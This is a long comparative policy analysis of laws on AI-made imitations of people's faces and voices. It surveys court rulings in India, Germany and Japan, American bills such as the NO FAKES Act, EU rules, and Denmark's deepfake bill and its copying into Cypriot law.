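# Will national rules on AI imitation of people converge, and how?

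## Rights against imitation and what convergence means

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made imitation of a real person's face, voice or performance. Cheap software can make one from ordinary recordings, and courts and legislatures in many countries are deciding who may make one, who may publish one and what the imitated person can do about it. These countries start from different laws. German law treats a voice as part of its owner's personality, several American states treat a person's identity as a kind of property, and the United Kingdom recognises no general right in one's own image. AI companies offer much the same products in all these countries, so whether the rules converge matters a good deal to them and to performers.

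### One cloned voice, several legal systems

Asha Bhosle sang for Indian films for more than seven decades. In September 2025, when she was 92, her lawyers went to court in Mumbai over a website that let anyone turn any recording into her voice, and over YouTube videos in which an imitation of her voice performed songs she had never sung. Nobody knew who had uploaded the videos. The website belonged to Mayk Inc, a company based in Los Angeles whose products included a voice tool called covers.ai, according to the music conference Mondo.NYC. Such tools commonly use retrieval-based voice conversion, an open-source algorithm that, as the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO explains, clones a voice from existing audio, so the singer need not cooperate or even know.

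In *Asha Bhosle v Mayk Inc* (2025), the Bombay High Court granted an interim injunction, an order that holds until the case is fully heard. The judge took the provisional view that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's, without permission, violates the celebrity's personality rights. Mayk had to stop using Bhosle's name, voice, manner of singing, image and signature. Google had to remove the listed YouTube videos, which its lawyer had offered to do while asking for two days to consider the wider demands. Mayk did not appear, so the judge heard no argument in its defence, which makes the order a weaker precedent than its wording suggests.

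Suppose somebody in Berlin plays one of the songs. A German court could ask whether the song infringes Bhosle's rights in Germany. An American court could ask the same about a company in Los Angeles, and the Indian court has already asked it about an Indian singer. None of them can decide the question for the other two. The clauses the judge granted have no territorial limit, but a Los Angeles company that ignores them risks little unless it has business or assets in India.

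### What the legal tools protect

Bhosle's injunction covers personality rights, publicity rights, a performer's moral rights and passing off, and a lawyer in another country would add others. These claims overlap heavily and are easiest to tell apart by whose interest each one protects. Alma Eggers's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) helps here by sorting the harms done by deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that look or sound real. A pornographic deepfake injures the dignity of the person it depicts, an imitation song reduces a performer's income, and a political deepfake mainly deceives the public.

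The personality right, which protects a person's identity and which its holder usually cannot transfer, is based mainly on dignity. French courts developed it from the Civil Code's article on private life. Germany has a statute on images and a broader general right of personality derived from the constitution. In August 2025, the Berlin Regional Court considered voice cloning under the German right, in a case that the dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, brought against a YouTuber (IPKat, *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning*, 2025). The YouTuber, who had 190,000 subscribers and an online shop, had narrated two videos in a cloned voice. The defence was that the AI software had suggested the voice, that the YouTuber had paid for it, and that the videos were satire.

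The court, LG Berlin II (2025), rejected all of this. No German statute covers voices, but the judges held that the general right of personality, which grew out of dignity, does. They also held that an imitation by machine counts the same as one by a human mimic, which a Hamburg court had treated as an infringement in a 1989 case about a dead comedian's voice. Paying the software company was no defence, since nobody had shown that Lehmann had consented to the clone. The satire was aimed at the government, and the voice was used to draw viewers to the shop. Lehmann received €2,000 per video, the judges' estimate of what a licence would have cost.

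Data protection law and criminal law are closely related to dignity-based protection. Data protection law gives people control over information about themselves. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who processes personal data needs consent or one of a few other legal grounds. The Berlin judges also checked the cloned voice against those grounds and reached the same result. Criminal law lets the state prosecute, which matters to victims who cannot afford a lawsuit. Denmark already punishes identity theft and the unjustified production of sexual material, according to Karttunen's European Parliament briefing, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*. An EU directive on violence against women covers the sharing of intimate deepfakes without consent. An often-cited but old estimate puts the pornographic share of deepfakes at about 96 per cent. If that is roughly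 right, the lawsuits of famous performers are a poor guide to what most victims need.

The right of publicity, which is mainly American, protects income by letting people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice, often as property. A current test is the class action that the country singer Jason Isbell and other musicians filed in August 2026 against Suno, a company whose software generates songs from text or audio prompts. According to ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026), the musicians allege that their identities are property and that Suno built a product out of them, so that a user can type in an artist's name and get a variant of that artist's music. They make no copyright claim. According to Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026), by late November sixteen more artists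 had joined and a judge had refused to dismiss the suit, which means only that the claim may go forward.

A neighbouring right is a right close to copyright, such as a performer's right in a performance. It too mostly protects income, and a Danish bill would create one in everybody's face and voice. But the provision that Bhosle invoked, section 38-B of India's Copyright Act, also protects dignity, by letting performers object to distortions that harm their reputation. Passing off, a claim in English-derived legal systems, stops traders from falsely presenting goods as coming from or endorsed by someone else. It protects the goodwill in a name and applies only if customers could be deceived. The Berlin court similarly asked whether a sizeable part of the audience would think that Lehmann had agreed to the narration, and the IPKat compared the reasoning to trade mark law.

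Labelling duties protect the public's trust. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of certain AI-generated content. Listeners learn from a label that a machine made the song, but the singer gets no veto or fee. A properly labelled clone of Bhosle's voice would still fall under the Mumbai injunction. In the Berlin case, the missing label was one of several aggravating factors.

Because of these differences of purpose, two countries may both forbid unauthorised voice clones and still disagree on whether an actor can sell a voice outright to a studio. A property right can allow that sale, while a traditional continental personality right does not, though licences for particular uses are common. The copyright scholar P. Bernt Hugenholtz would leave each harm to the law that already covers it, while Eggers, on Verfassungsblog, wants a new intellectual property right for commercial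 uses, with strong moral rights attached.

### Convergence in text, in result and in practice

Convergence can be in text, where statutes or treaties read alike; in result, where courts decide similar cases alike; or in practice, where services behave alike even if statutes and judgments differ. People often infer one from another, but each can occur without the others.

Countries bound by the same treaty can still end up with different results. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life, and the European Court of Human Rights derives from it a person's control over the use of their image. The article binds Germany, France and the United Kingdom, but the United Kingdom, unlike the other two, has no freestanding right to one's own image. In labour law, many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but welfare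 spending rose after ratification only in the developed ones.

On voice cloning, by contrast, courts have reached similar results under different laws. On 30 September 2026 a Tokyo court held that a TikTok account had infringed the publicity rights of the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda by narrating more than 180 videos in a clone of his voice. Yamaguchi (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, that it was the first Japanese ruling to acknowledge a right to one's voice. The presiding judge called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". Courts in Berlin, Mumbai and Tokyo have all ruled against the cloner, though no statute in Germany or Japan mentions cloned voices in the terms the judges used and no treaty links the three decisions.

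However, the courts agree on less than it seems. The Berlin court asked about audience confusion, while the Tokyo court looked for an obvious intention to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. The precedent the Bombay High Court relied on requires the plaintiff to be an identifiable celebrity and the defendant to have used that identity for commercial gain. Using a famous voice to sell something meets all three tests, but a schoolteacher whose pupils clone her voice for a joke fails the Indian test because she is not a celebrity, and would have trouble with the Japanese one. The remedies also differed. The Berlin court awarded a licence fee, the Bombay High Court granted a pre-trial injunction, and the Tokyo court did not order deletion because the account had already closed.

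Practice can change without a new law or court judgment. In 2024 OpenAI announced it would halt one of ChatGPT's voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson said it sounded "eerily similar" to hers. When a company withdraws a voice, users lose it both in countries with strong voice rights and in countries with none. Private contracts work in a similar way. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey licensed their voices to the cloning company ElevenLabs in 2025, and the terms of such a deal can affect what users get more than their local law does.

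### Three routes and four mechanisms

People who expect convergence usually think it will happen in one of three ways. Legislatures may copy rules from other legal systems, which lawyers call legal transplants. A large economy may use tariffs, market access or a trade agreement to change another country's law. Or companies may apply one country's rule to their users everywhere. The best-known example is the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules abroad.

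Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) offer a more general scheme in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, which tries to explain why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread so quickly in the late twentieth century. They define diffusion as a government's decisions depending systematically on earlier choices in other countries, and they distinguish four mechanisms. In coercion, a stronger state, or an institution it influences, changes what a weaker state stands to gain or lose. In competition, governments match their rivals for fear of losing investment or exports. In learning, evidence from abroad changes beliefs about what works. In emulation, governments adopt what peers, experts or prestigious countries regard as proper, without good evidence that it works.

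Trade pressure is a form of coercion. To establish coercion, Simmons and colleagues require a named actor, proof that the actor favoured the policy, and a channel for the pressure. For digital replicas, the evidence would be that countries changed their law after a negotiation in which the stronger side had asked for the change, and that adopters depend on that side's market more than holdouts do. Some doubt would remain even then, because a minister who already wanted a replica law could welcome having it imposed through a trade clause. The political scientist James Vreeland has similarly argued that governments often take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose the conditions.

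A country that copies another's law may be learning from it or emulating it, and the dates help to tell which. Learning requires results from the country that went first, such as quicker removals or fewer fraudulent clones. A parliament that copies a statute before any court has applied it cannot know whether the statute works, so this looks like emulation. Emulation probably follows shared language, legal tradition or professional contacts, and laws adopted this way are the most likely to go unenforced, as with the labour treaties. In practice the two are hard to separate, because governments learn mostly from countries they already watch.

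Competition seems to fit this case least well. It requires a policy that shifts investment or exports fairly soon, as corporate tax can. A government might court AI firms with loose replica rules or film studios with strict ones, so competition could push the rules in either direction. A firm with German users also has to take German law into account wherever its offices are, so it gains little by moving.

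The company route does not fit the scheme well either, since the scheme concerns government decisions. A service can behave identically in forty countries without any of their parliaments acting. Evidence for this route would be services that refuse the same requests, or require the same proof of consent, in countries with different laws, and that change when a deadline arrives in one large or strict market. Geo-blocking, where a company withholds content or a function from users in a particular country, would be evidence against it. The company route can still contribute to the others, because a firm that already bears the cost of a strict rule has a motive to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that its competitors bear it too.

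### Common cause or influence

Countries may also end up with similar rules because they met the same problem at the same time, without influencing one another. Simmons and colleagues treat such independent decisions as the null hypothesis, which researchers have to rule out before they can claim diffusion. One account of economic liberalisation comes close to this explanation. Falling transport and communication costs made closed economies more expensive everywhere, and governments responded. Voice-cloning software is a similar shock, as was the camera, which prompted the emergence of image rights, as Eggers notes on Verfassungsblog.

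It will be harder to tell whether countries are influencing one another or responding separately to the same cause than it was for democracy. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward could reason that income and education change slowly, so a sudden regional cluster of new democracies was probably due in part to neighbours' influence. That argument does not work for digital replicas, because the domestic cause, the technology, changed quickly and almost everywhere at once. A steep rise in the number of replica laws would therefore be weak evidence that countries had influenced one another. Even the S-shaped curve that researchers associate with diffusion (a few early adopters, a rush, then a levelling off) could come from a technology that reached some countries slightly before others.

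Details that the technology leaves open are better evidence of copying. Any country with a cloning problem might require consent, but nothing about cloning suggests that protection should last exactly fifty years after death, as it would under the Danish bill. If other statutes use the same number, copying becomes more likely, though drafters could also have taken it from copyright treaties, where it is a familiar term. A shared odd phrase or peculiar exception would be stronger evidence.

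The cases that courts cite offer similar evidence. The Berlin judges relied on the Hamburg decision of 1989, the German Federal Court of Justice and German commentators. The Bombay High Court relied on its own 2024 ruling for the singer Arijit Singh and a 2025 Delhi ruling for the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan. Neither court cited a foreign judgment on voices, which favours common cause. Yet the Bombay order and the Tokyo ruling both refer to publicity rights, so judges who decided independently in 2025 and 2026 relied partly on a concept that their legal systems had borrowed from the United States decades earlier.

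## What national rules say in 2026

The United States has no national right over a person's face or voice, only differing state laws. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create such a right, is more detailed than most likeness laws worldwide, so it is convenient to compare other laws with it.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act has gone through four versions in about three years, according to a law firm's briefing (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026): a discussion draft in 2023, bills in 2024 and 2025, and the current S. 4591, which its sponsors introduced with a House companion bill, H.R. 8915, on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, though some members had free speech concerns (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Its supporters include the big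 record companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026).

Even so, the bill is still stalled at the start of December. On 30 September Blackburn, one of its two lead sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and had voted for the bill in June, objected on free-speech grounds. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

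The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It covers performances that never happened and real ones whose fundamental character has been altered. It doesn't cover human mimics, whereas the Berlin judges in the Lehmann case treated human and AI imitation alike. Everyone has the right, famous or not. The schoolteacher whose pupils clone her voice would have a claim here unless a court regarded the clone as parody, though her claim would fail in India.

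The bill classifies the right as property, but the owner cannot sell it while alive, only license it, and creditors cannot take it in bankruptcy. A licence must be in writing, include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" and last no more than ten years. The committee deleted words that would have let an agent sign for a living adult. A child's licence needs court approval, can last at most five years and ends when the child turns 18. None of these limits applies where a union agreement on digital replicas governs the licence. A studio may keep showing a film after the licence for the replica in it expires, so the ten-year limit restricts new uses more than existing ones.

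After death the right passes to heirs for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, until at most 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use in the previous two years and file a notice with the Copyright Office. The committee added that a recording or film still on sale, in which the person is readily identifiable, counts as public use. The heirs of a singer whose albums stay on streaming services can probably keep the right for the full 70 years, while the heirs of someone who never recorded anything will usually lose it after ten years. The right also covers people who died before the act.

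Under the bill, liability begins when someone makes a replica available to the public, so a person who clones a voice and keeps the file on a laptop breaks no rule. The maker of a tool is liable only if the tool is primarily designed to imitate "specifically identified" people without permission, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed that way. A website offering a menu of famous singers, such as Asha Bhosle, would probably meet this test. A general voice cloner that works from any sample a user uploads probably would not, and the bill expressly protects such products from liability for what their users publish.

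The exceptions cover news, documentary and biographical work, satire, parody, criticism and fleeting use, but none of them covers sexually explicit replicas. A documentary loses its protection if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. The committee also limited liability for purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is unknown or whose likeness has no commercial value, which matters to studios that create characters by computer. Neither a disclaimer nor a statement that AI made the content is a defence.

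The bill sets up a notice-and-takedown system, which Donaldson traces to American copyright law. Platforms must remove content "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" after a valid complaint, with no fixed number of hours. Sites that host user uploads must also remove later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the first, although a slightly edited copy may not match. The uploader can contest the removal in a notarised statement, and the platform may then restore the material after 14 days unless the complainant sues. The bill imposes no other duty to monitor. An individual who violates the right owes at least $5,000 per work, and a company that does not run a platform owes at least $25,000. A platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply risks up to $750,000 per work.

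If Congress passed the bill, American law would still vary from state to state. The bill would override state-law claims over replicas in expressive works such as films and songs, but it would leave in place every state law that existed on 2 January 2025, as well as state statutes on sexual and election-related replicas.

### American laws already in force

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which Donaldson names as one of the survivors, added the voice to the state's existing protection of name and likeness. In Tennessee the right is property that its owner can sell outright, which the federal bill would forbid. The right lasts for ten years after death and then for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially. The act also covers makers of software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The federal bill has similar clauses on the ten-year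 term and on such software, and Blackburn represents Tennessee.

California protects celebrities for 70 years after death, and a 2024 amendment applied that protection to digital replicas in films and recordings, with minimum damages of $10,000. New York protects performers for 40 years after death. In both states, a contract clause that lets a studio use a replica in place of work a living performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. Both contract laws took effect on 1 January 2025, one day before the federal bill's cut-off. Both laws and the bill use the same words about intended uses, and SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios used nearly the same ones. This is good evidence of copying, but only within one country, and the same union had an interest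 in every text.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including a "digital forgery". U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a digital forgery as a computer-made or altered intimate depiction that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one, so an obvious cartoon does not count. Consent must be affirmative, conscious and voluntary. For images of minors, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors must instead prove an intent to humiliate, harass or arouse, according to Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The same report mentions exceptions for good-faith disclosure to the police and for medical, scientific and educational purposes. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor, according to National Law Review's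 *US Enacts Take It Down Act* (2025).

The act also requires platforms to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, after its chairman sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and X. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

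The act does not expressly let victims sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. It also does not punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake and shows it to nobody. Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would fill both gaps by letting victims sue anyone who knowingly made, shared, or requested and received such an image, for $150,000, or $250,000 where there is a link to assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by late November, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

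### The European Union

EU law on imitation is mostly about labels and tools. Article 50 of the AI Act splits the labelling duty between providers and users of generative systems. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), providers must mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Users who make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though in an evidently artistic work they can do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a teenager who posts a cloned voice for fun has no duty under Article 50, but the software's provider does.

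Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start machine-readable marking, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The details are in a voluntary code of practice, and companies that don't follow it must comply some other way. The Commission published a second draft of the code on 5 March 2026 and scheduled the final version for early June. It has also drafted guidelines on the same duties, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

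The EU took only a few months to ban AI systems that make non-consensual sexual content. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include the ban, and the Council and the Parliament each added a version in early 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Its two new prohibitions, one on intimate material and one on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December, the date given in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

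The EU ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the deal negotiators reached in May, summarised in Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a company may not market a system built to make such images, or any system without reasonable safety measures against them. General image generators therefore need safeguards to be lawful, whereas the NO FAKES Act would not restrict general-purpose tools. Violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

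The ban covers only the EU market. The digital-rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure, and that companies in the EU can still export systems that are illegal to sell at home. The second objection matters more for convergence, because a rule that does not cover exports gives European developers no reason to build one safe version for every market.

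No EU law gives people a general right over their likeness. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore protection against AI imitation of personal characteristics, and the Commission replied that it will "examine" the issue under copyright, personality rights or AI policy. Denmark, Cyprus and the Netherlands have their own texts.

### France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom

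In May 2024 France extended Article 226-8 of its Criminal Code, an old offence about doctored recordings, to AI-generated images and speech of a person who did not consent. It is not an offence if the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher states it. Online publication raises the maximum sentence from one year in prison to two. A separate article on sexual deepfakes has no exception for labelled content, and the maximum for online publication is three years. Both offences cover showing the content to others. In civil law the courts protect everyone's image, but the right ends at death, and heirs can sue only for their own injury.

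Italy's AI law of September 2025 created an offence that covers much more than sexual content. Under Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code, anyone who shares AI-falsified images, video or voices without a person's consent faces one to five years in prison if the content could deceive and causes that person unjust harm. The maximum sentence is well above France's, but the need to prove harm will keep many cases out of court.

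Germany's 1907 image statute requires consent for distributing or publicly displaying a person's picture. For ten years after the person's death, that consent must come from the relatives. The statute has exceptions for public events and figures of contemporary history, and it has no clause on voices. In 2024 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, proposed an offence of violating personality rights through realistic digital forgeries, with up to two years in prison in ordinary cases and five in serious ones. The EU directive on violence against women requires every member state to punish the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027.

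British law is nearly the reverse of German law, with strict rules on sexual images and few on other imitations. The Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended, punishes sharing an intimate image that "shows or appears to show" another person, which includes deepfakes. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. People imitated in other ways can turn to the law on passing off, data protection and defamation. In its copyright consultation of December 2024, the government asked whether the country should adopt a personality right.

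### China, South Korea, Japan, India and Brazil

China has the clearest general rule of any country here. Its Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids infringing someone's portrait right by forging their image with information technology, and applies the portrait rules to voices as far as they fit. Nobody may make, use or publish a portrait without consent, apart from listed exceptions such as news reporting. Personality rights cannot be transferred or inherited, but people can license their portraits. Either side can end a licence with no clear term after reasonable notice. Close relatives can sue on behalf of the dead. Under separate rules from 2023, providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person and get their consent. Since September 2025, providers must also add visible or audible labels, and hidden labels in the file data.

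South Korea has the harshest criminal law. After a wave of deepfakes of schoolgirls and teachers in 2024, legislators removed the requirement that the maker intended to distribute the image. Making or distributing a sexual deepfake is now punishable by up to seven years in prison, and buying, keeping or watching one by up to three. The civil protection is much narrower. The unfair competition statute forbids commercial use of the name, face or voice of a person who is widely known and whose identity has economic value. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels on realistic synthetic content and lets artistic works carry them in a way that does not hinder display or enjoyment of the work. The EU's AI Act has almost the same wording.

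Japan has no comparable labelling duty and no statute on likeness. Its Supreme Court recognised a publicity right in 2012, and the Tokyo judges applied that court's test in the Tsuda case. A statute in force since 2025 requires the largest platforms to respond to removal requests about rights violations, normally within seven days.

India's government has left the personality right to the courts and has regulated platforms instead. Amended rules under the Information Technology Act took effect on 20 February 2026. They require labels on realistic synthetic content and give platforms two hours, down from 24, to remove intimate images and electronic impersonations after the person shown complains. The deadline also covers non-sexual impersonations, such as one of a film star selling shoes.

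Brazil's constitution protects a person's image and voice, and its Civil Code lets the person, or close relatives after the person's death, stop uses of the image that are commercial or harm reputation. These rights are not transferable. Since 2018 the Criminal Code has punished making a montage that places a person in a nude or sexual scene with up to a year's detention. This offence covers sexual deepfakes. A 2025 law raises the penalty for psychological violence against women by half when the offender used AI to alter the victim's image or voice. In December 2024 the Senate passed a general AI bill with labelling duties and sent it to the lower house.

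### Where the texts agree

The table compares the NO FAKES bill with the national rules of ten countries. "Older offences" means laws, such as those on obscenity or defamation, that do not mention fabricated images.

| | Who has civil protection | Sale or licence in life | After death | Criminal law on sexual deepfakes | Duty to label | Removal after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, in force | Varies by state | Varies; sale allowed in Tennessee | 40 years in New York, 70 in California | Publishing, 2 years | No general federal duty | 48 hours, intimate images |
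| US, NO FAKES bill | Everyone | Licence only, 10 years | 10 to 70 years | None | None, and a label is no defence | As soon as feasible, all replicas |
| France | Everyone, through courts | Licence | Heirs' own injury only | Sharing, 3 years online | EU rule | Promptly, under EU law |
| Italy | Everyone | Licence | Relatives, no fixed term | Sharing, 5 years | EU rule | Promptly, under EU law |
| Germany | Everyone; voice through courts | Licence | 10 years for images | Older offences; new one proposed in 2024 | EU rule | Promptly, under EU law |
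| UK | No general right | By contract | None | Making and sharing, 2 years for the gravest sharing | No | Swiftly |
| China | Everyone, voice included | Licence only | Relatives, no fixed term | Older offences | Yes | Promptly |
| South Korea | Well-known people, by statute | Not fixed by statute | Not fixed by statute | Making, sharing and viewing, 7 years | Yes | Without delay |
| Japan | Through courts, mainly the famous | Unsettled | Unsettled | Older offences | No | Answer within 7 days |
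| India | Through courts, mainly the famous | Licence | Disputed | Older offences | Yes | 2 hours |
| Brazil | Everyone | Licence only | Relatives, no fixed term | Making, 1 year | Proposed | Diligently |

The ten countries' rules are most alike on sexual deepfakes. At least six of the countries have an offence whose text covers fabricated or altered images, and the other four can prosecute some cases under older laws. In all ten, a platform that ignores a valid complaint about such an image risks a fine or liability. The deadlines for removing the images differ widely, though the British government said in February 2026 that it would put the American limit of 48 hours into its own law.

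For labels, the count is also six of ten countries, but this overstates agreement because France, Italy and Germany share one EU regulation. Counted by lawmaker, four of eight impose a general labelling duty: the EU, China, South Korea and India.

National rules differ much more on a general right over one's likeness. Of the ten, only China and Brazil protect both image and voice for everybody in their national code or constitution. Elsewhere, protection depends on judges, on fame, on the state one lives in or, in the United Kingdom, on finding another claim that fits. Protection after death varies most, from none to 70 years.

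Countries therefore agree most on rules about sexual images and their removal, and to a lesser degree on labels. The US Congress shows the same split. Cruz, who stopped the NO FAKES Act, sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he called the only major AI bill to become law in this Congress during the September dispute, Raw Story reported. An offence covering sexual images is easier to pass because it protects nobody's income and restricts little speech that a politician would want to defend.

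The six specific offences still differ over private conduct. South Korea, Brazil and the United Kingdom punish making the image, while the American federal, French and Italian offences apply only once somebody shares it. Someone who uses an app to generate a nude picture of a colleague and never shares it commits a crime in London, but not under France's deepfake article.

The texts also differ on whether a label protects the publisher. A French publisher who states clearly that AI made a non-sexual clip of a politician commits no offence under Article 226-8, though the politician may still have a civil claim. Under the NO FAKES Act, the same statement would be no defence, and the publisher would have to show that the clip was news, satire or another listed exception.

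## The case that countries will copy each other's laws

In March 2026 the parliament of Cyprus gave everybody a right against deepfakes of their face and voice. The text closely follows a Danish bill that had not yet passed. This is the best evidence so far that countries will copy each other's replica laws. If other legislatures are as willing to adopt foreign rules that no court has tested, likeness law could become similar across much of Europe within a few years, without a treaty or outside pressure.

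### From Washington to Nicosia

The American bills came first, with the NO FAKES Act in 2023. Hugenholtz (2026), in *Deepfakes*, writes that the Act inspired both the Danish bill and a Dutch one, though he doesn't explain how. The Danish and Dutch drafters may well have borrowed the idea, since all three bills give everybody a right that can last for decades after they die. They did not copy the wording, though. The Danish text has nothing like the American rules on how long a licence may run or how heirs renew the right.

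Denmark's proposal dates from 26 June 2025, when the three governing parties and six others agreed to amend the Copyright Act. On 7 July the culture ministry opened a consultation on a first draft, *Proposal for Act amending the Copyright Act*, which was to take effect on 31 March 2026. Denmark then had to notify the draft to the European Commission, because EU law lets the Commission and other governments comment on national rules that affect online services. The notified version, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025/0654/DK), moved the start date to 1 July 2026 and added a paragraph that would let people publish imitations under two existing copyright exceptions concerning news reporting.

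Denmark missed both dates. On 8 October 2026 a new culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a new bill and said she hoped it could take effect at the start of 2027, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. Stampe's party, the Social Liberals, had backed the 2025 agreement from outside the government that proposed it, so support for the idea does not depend on one cabinet. No further step on the bill has been confirmed since October. If parliament keeps to Stampe's timetable, Denmark will get its law about nine months after Cyprus did.

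Cyprus acted faster by skipping public consultation and parliamentary debate. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that the House of Representatives passed Law 29(I)/2026 without either, and that the new provisions follow the Danish bill closely but in less detail.

Two other countries often appear in accounts of the Danish bill's influence, but the evidence for both is weaker. Karttunen reports that the Danish culture minister of 2025 said Ireland had announced it would follow the Danish rules, but the minister was proposing those rules, and an Irish text is needed to confirm the claim. The Netherlands does have a bill, by the member of parliament Rosemarijn Dral, but she did not take the idea from Denmark. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) traces her bill to an article published in October 2024, eight months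 before the Danish agreement. Dral's explanatory memorandum (*Wet naburig recht deepfakes van personen*) also cites a 2024 article by Visser, a Dutch copyright scholar, whose title means "Deepfakes under a neighbouring right".

Only the copying from Denmark to Cyprus is well documented, but conditions are good for more. Denmark promoted its approach while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2025. The notification procedure also made an English translation of the draft available to every ministry in Europe and beyond, so drafters who need a deepfake clause can find one quickly. Turkey's trade ministry, for example, keeps a copy on its website about technical barriers to trade.

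### What Cyprus copied and what it changed

Section 73a, the central provision of the Danish draft, forbids making a realistic digital imitation of someone's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The protection lasts until 50 years after the year of the person's death. It does not cover imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

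Section 65a gives performers a parallel right against imitations of their performances, with exceptions taken from a long list of ordinary copyright provisions. Section 86a extends the general right in section 73a to all natural persons, including foreigners, but the performers' right covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area (EEA). An Indian singer such as Asha Bhosle could therefore object in Denmark to a clone of her voice under section 73a, but could not use the performers' right unless she lived in the EEA.

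Cyprus kept this structure in its copyright law, where section 49 protects performers and section 50 protects everyone's bodily form, voice, and biometric and behavioural features.

| | Denmark, notified draft | Cyprus, in force | Netherlands, Dral's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone, plus a separate right for performers | Everyone, plus a separate right for performers | Everyone, in a single right |
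| What it covers | Realistic digital imitations | "Deepfake" as in the EU's AI Act | "Deepfake" as in the AI Act, of people only |
| What needs consent | Publishing | Publishing | Making, copying, selling and publishing |
| After death | 50 years | 50 years | Up to 70 years |
| Satire | Allowed, unless dangerous misinformation | Allowed, unless dangerous disinformation | Allowed, if labelled |
| Sale and licence | Consent for the general right; performers can license and assign | No express rule | Written licence; sale only to the producer of a particular film or recording |
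| Criminal penalty | None in the new sections | Yes | Yes, for intentional making and spreading |

The first two columns share arbitrary details that suggest copying: two separate rights, a term of exactly 50 years after death, and a satire exception that excludes dangerous falsehoods.

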